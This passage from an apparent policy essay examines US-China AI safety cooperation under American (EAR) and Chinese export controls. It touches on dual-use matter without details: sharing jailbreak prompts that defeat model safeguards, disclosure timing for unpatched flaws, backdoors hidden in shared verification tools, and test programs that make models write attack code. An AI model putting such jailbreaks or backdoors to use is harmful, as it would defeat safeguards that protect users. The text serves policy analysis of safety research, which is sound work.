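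A reader in Beijing therefore gets METR's conclusion without most of the evidence. The conclusion still helps a Chinese safety team that trusts METR decide whether to take Anthropic's claims seriously, but it doesn't help the team repeat the measurement. A Chinese evaluator might be able to do for Chinese labs what METR does for Anthropic. The two evaluators could then compare public conclusions without sharing their countries' secrets, but each side would have to believe that the other's evaluator was independent.

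### Telling one company or telling everyone

Critics of the present rule can point out that some safety findings are useful to one recipient but dangerous to share with everyone else. For example, Zhipu needs to see a prompt that defeats the safeguards of most language models, including its own, to block it. But, as with incident warnings, an American lab can more easily publish the details than share them with Zhipu alone.

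In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, gives it time to fix the product, and then publishes. If AI labs did this, they would warn OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek privately and publish once those companies had fixed their models. Zhipu would learn the details last, and its users, including Americans who download its open models, would be exposed longest.

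The United States has shared safety technology directly with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, this was possible because both countries wanted to prevent accidental escalation and early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

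The second reason also supports the defenders of openness. Washington could share the device because the explanation was fairly harmless, and an author has to believe roughly the same about a paper before publishing it. On this view, the safest test for sharing a file is whether it could be published. A lab cannot control a file once it has sent it, so it should send Zhipu only what would be safe in anyone's hands, and it can post anything that meets that standard.

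Publication has other advantages over private sharing. Anyone can find mistakes in a public method, and it reaches small developers who would never be on a private mailing list. Officials also don't have to judge whether each recipient deserves help.

But the filter depends on the author's judgement, and publishing something by mistake can't be undone. The Decoder reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A private message to the wrong company can also leak, but it may take longer to reach a criminal than a public post would.

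Openness seems the better rule for finished methods and tools, because their creators usually want as many users as possible. It works badly for warnings about unrepaired flaws, because that is when publishing is most dangerous and a developer's need for the warning is most urgent. Such warnings are probably a small part of safety exchange, but they may be more valuable than many papers. The rule that anything safe to share with one recipient is safe to share with everyone also doesn't account for timing. A jailbreak that is dangerous to publish on Monday may be harmless to publish by Friday if every developer has heard about it in between.

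### Which subjects suit rivals

Bucknall and colleagues presented their paper at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. They compare areas of technical safety work by asking what could go wrong if rival states worked on them together. They consider four dangers:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help one rival more than the other.
- It might expose secrets about other strategic technology.
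- It might give somebody an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judge research on verification and shared protocols to be easier for rivals than research on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification here means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The table lists their main concerns alongside the usual position under the EAR.

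| Area | Main concern in the paper | Usual position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Exposing details of chips or data centres; hidden backdoors | General ideas cause little difficulty; detailed chip and encryption designs may be on the control list |
| Protocols, such as a shared definition of an incident | States may use them to advance their own interests | Principles are outside the EAR |
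| Infrastructure, such as test software or a shared computer cluster | General-purpose resources can serve other ends | Public code is outside the EAR; advanced chips are tightly controlled |
| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability may help a rival | Mostly EAR99, except some biological and hacking material |

Verification is one of the areas the paper recommends, but it is also where researchers are most likely to need a chip design or an encryption program that BIS controls. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a partial way around this, since some proposed hardware checks would not depend on the AI chip's specification. They also suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Open development also fits the EAR's publication rule.

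Evaluations show the opposite mismatch, since the San Francisco team's method is ordinary EAR99 know-how, but Bucknall and colleagues would look harder at its brief training stage, which brings out hidden ability. They warn that such techniques can directly improve a rival's model. They give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers found made language models much better at many tasks. Some reasoning models now have this built into their standing instructions.

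That warning justifies caution, but how much depends on the technique. If brief training only reveals an ability that a rival could find in other ways, the rival gains little except a clearer view of its own risks. A new method that raised scores on every difficult task would help the rival more, but the EAR would probably treat both alike. The paper also notes that rivals could cooperate on less sensitive evaluations, such as how often a model makes false statements.

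The comparison rests on argument, not on a record of past projects, and its writers do not claim to have found the definitive areas for cooperation. Several work for organisations that promote international dialogue on AI, which may incline them to see opportunities. Still, they take the risks seriously, and their method of judging a project by its content improves on judging it only by the partner's name.

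Some American and Chinese researchers already routinely write AI safety papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, though most AI safety papers by Americans have no foreign co-author.

### What comes back from China

American researchers get material from China too. Zhipu openly released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. The weights of the newer GLM-5.3 went public in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The San Francisco team could download either model, run its test and publish the findings, which Zhipu's engineers could use to fix problems in the next version.

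The weights do not include Zhipu's failed experiments, and an American who wanted to know why the company chose a particular safeguard would have to ask it. US law does not restrict Zhipu's answer, but Chinese law may limit what the company can send.

### Beijing's controls on exporting AI

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options that ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Reuters reported in July that the talks also covered unreleased models.

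The proposal that followed was milder. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries asked for comments on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export. The catalogue dates from 2001 and already limited some AI exports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the version revised in July 2025 as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*.

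In answers to reporters the same day, the commerce ministry said the draft's test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not, so a company could sell answers from its model without permission under these rules. This is close to the position BIS held on remote access before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

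The draft also contains an exclusion much like § 734.7. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the controls. Unlike the American rule, the draft would require a Chinese company to have an "automatic" licence to open-source a restricted technology that is not yet public. The ministry says this licence would in practice come as soon as the company reported the export. Work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources would get similar treatment.

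Automatic licences are easy to obtain, but they let the government see what is about to be exported, and officials could later make them harder to get. The ministry, however, says that the draft does not target any country, that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that China wants to work with others on the risk of losing control of AI. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the ministry also wants to prevent misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves.

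Some duties applied at once. From 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and must decide for themselves whether a technology is listed. Comments closed on 15 November. So far the controls have not stopped the release of Chinese weights. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The news came from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said companies could carry on selling abroad "as usual".

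For safety research, the draft would be strictest on hacking and biology, which also cause difficulty under the EAR. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and some exports of technology involving disease-causing microbes. It would restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI.

If a Chinese institute built a program that makes a model write attack code, to test how dangerous the model is, the draft would probably bar the institute from sending the program to Boston. The easy licences for open-source releases seem to cover only restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The EAR would let an American lab post a similar program online.
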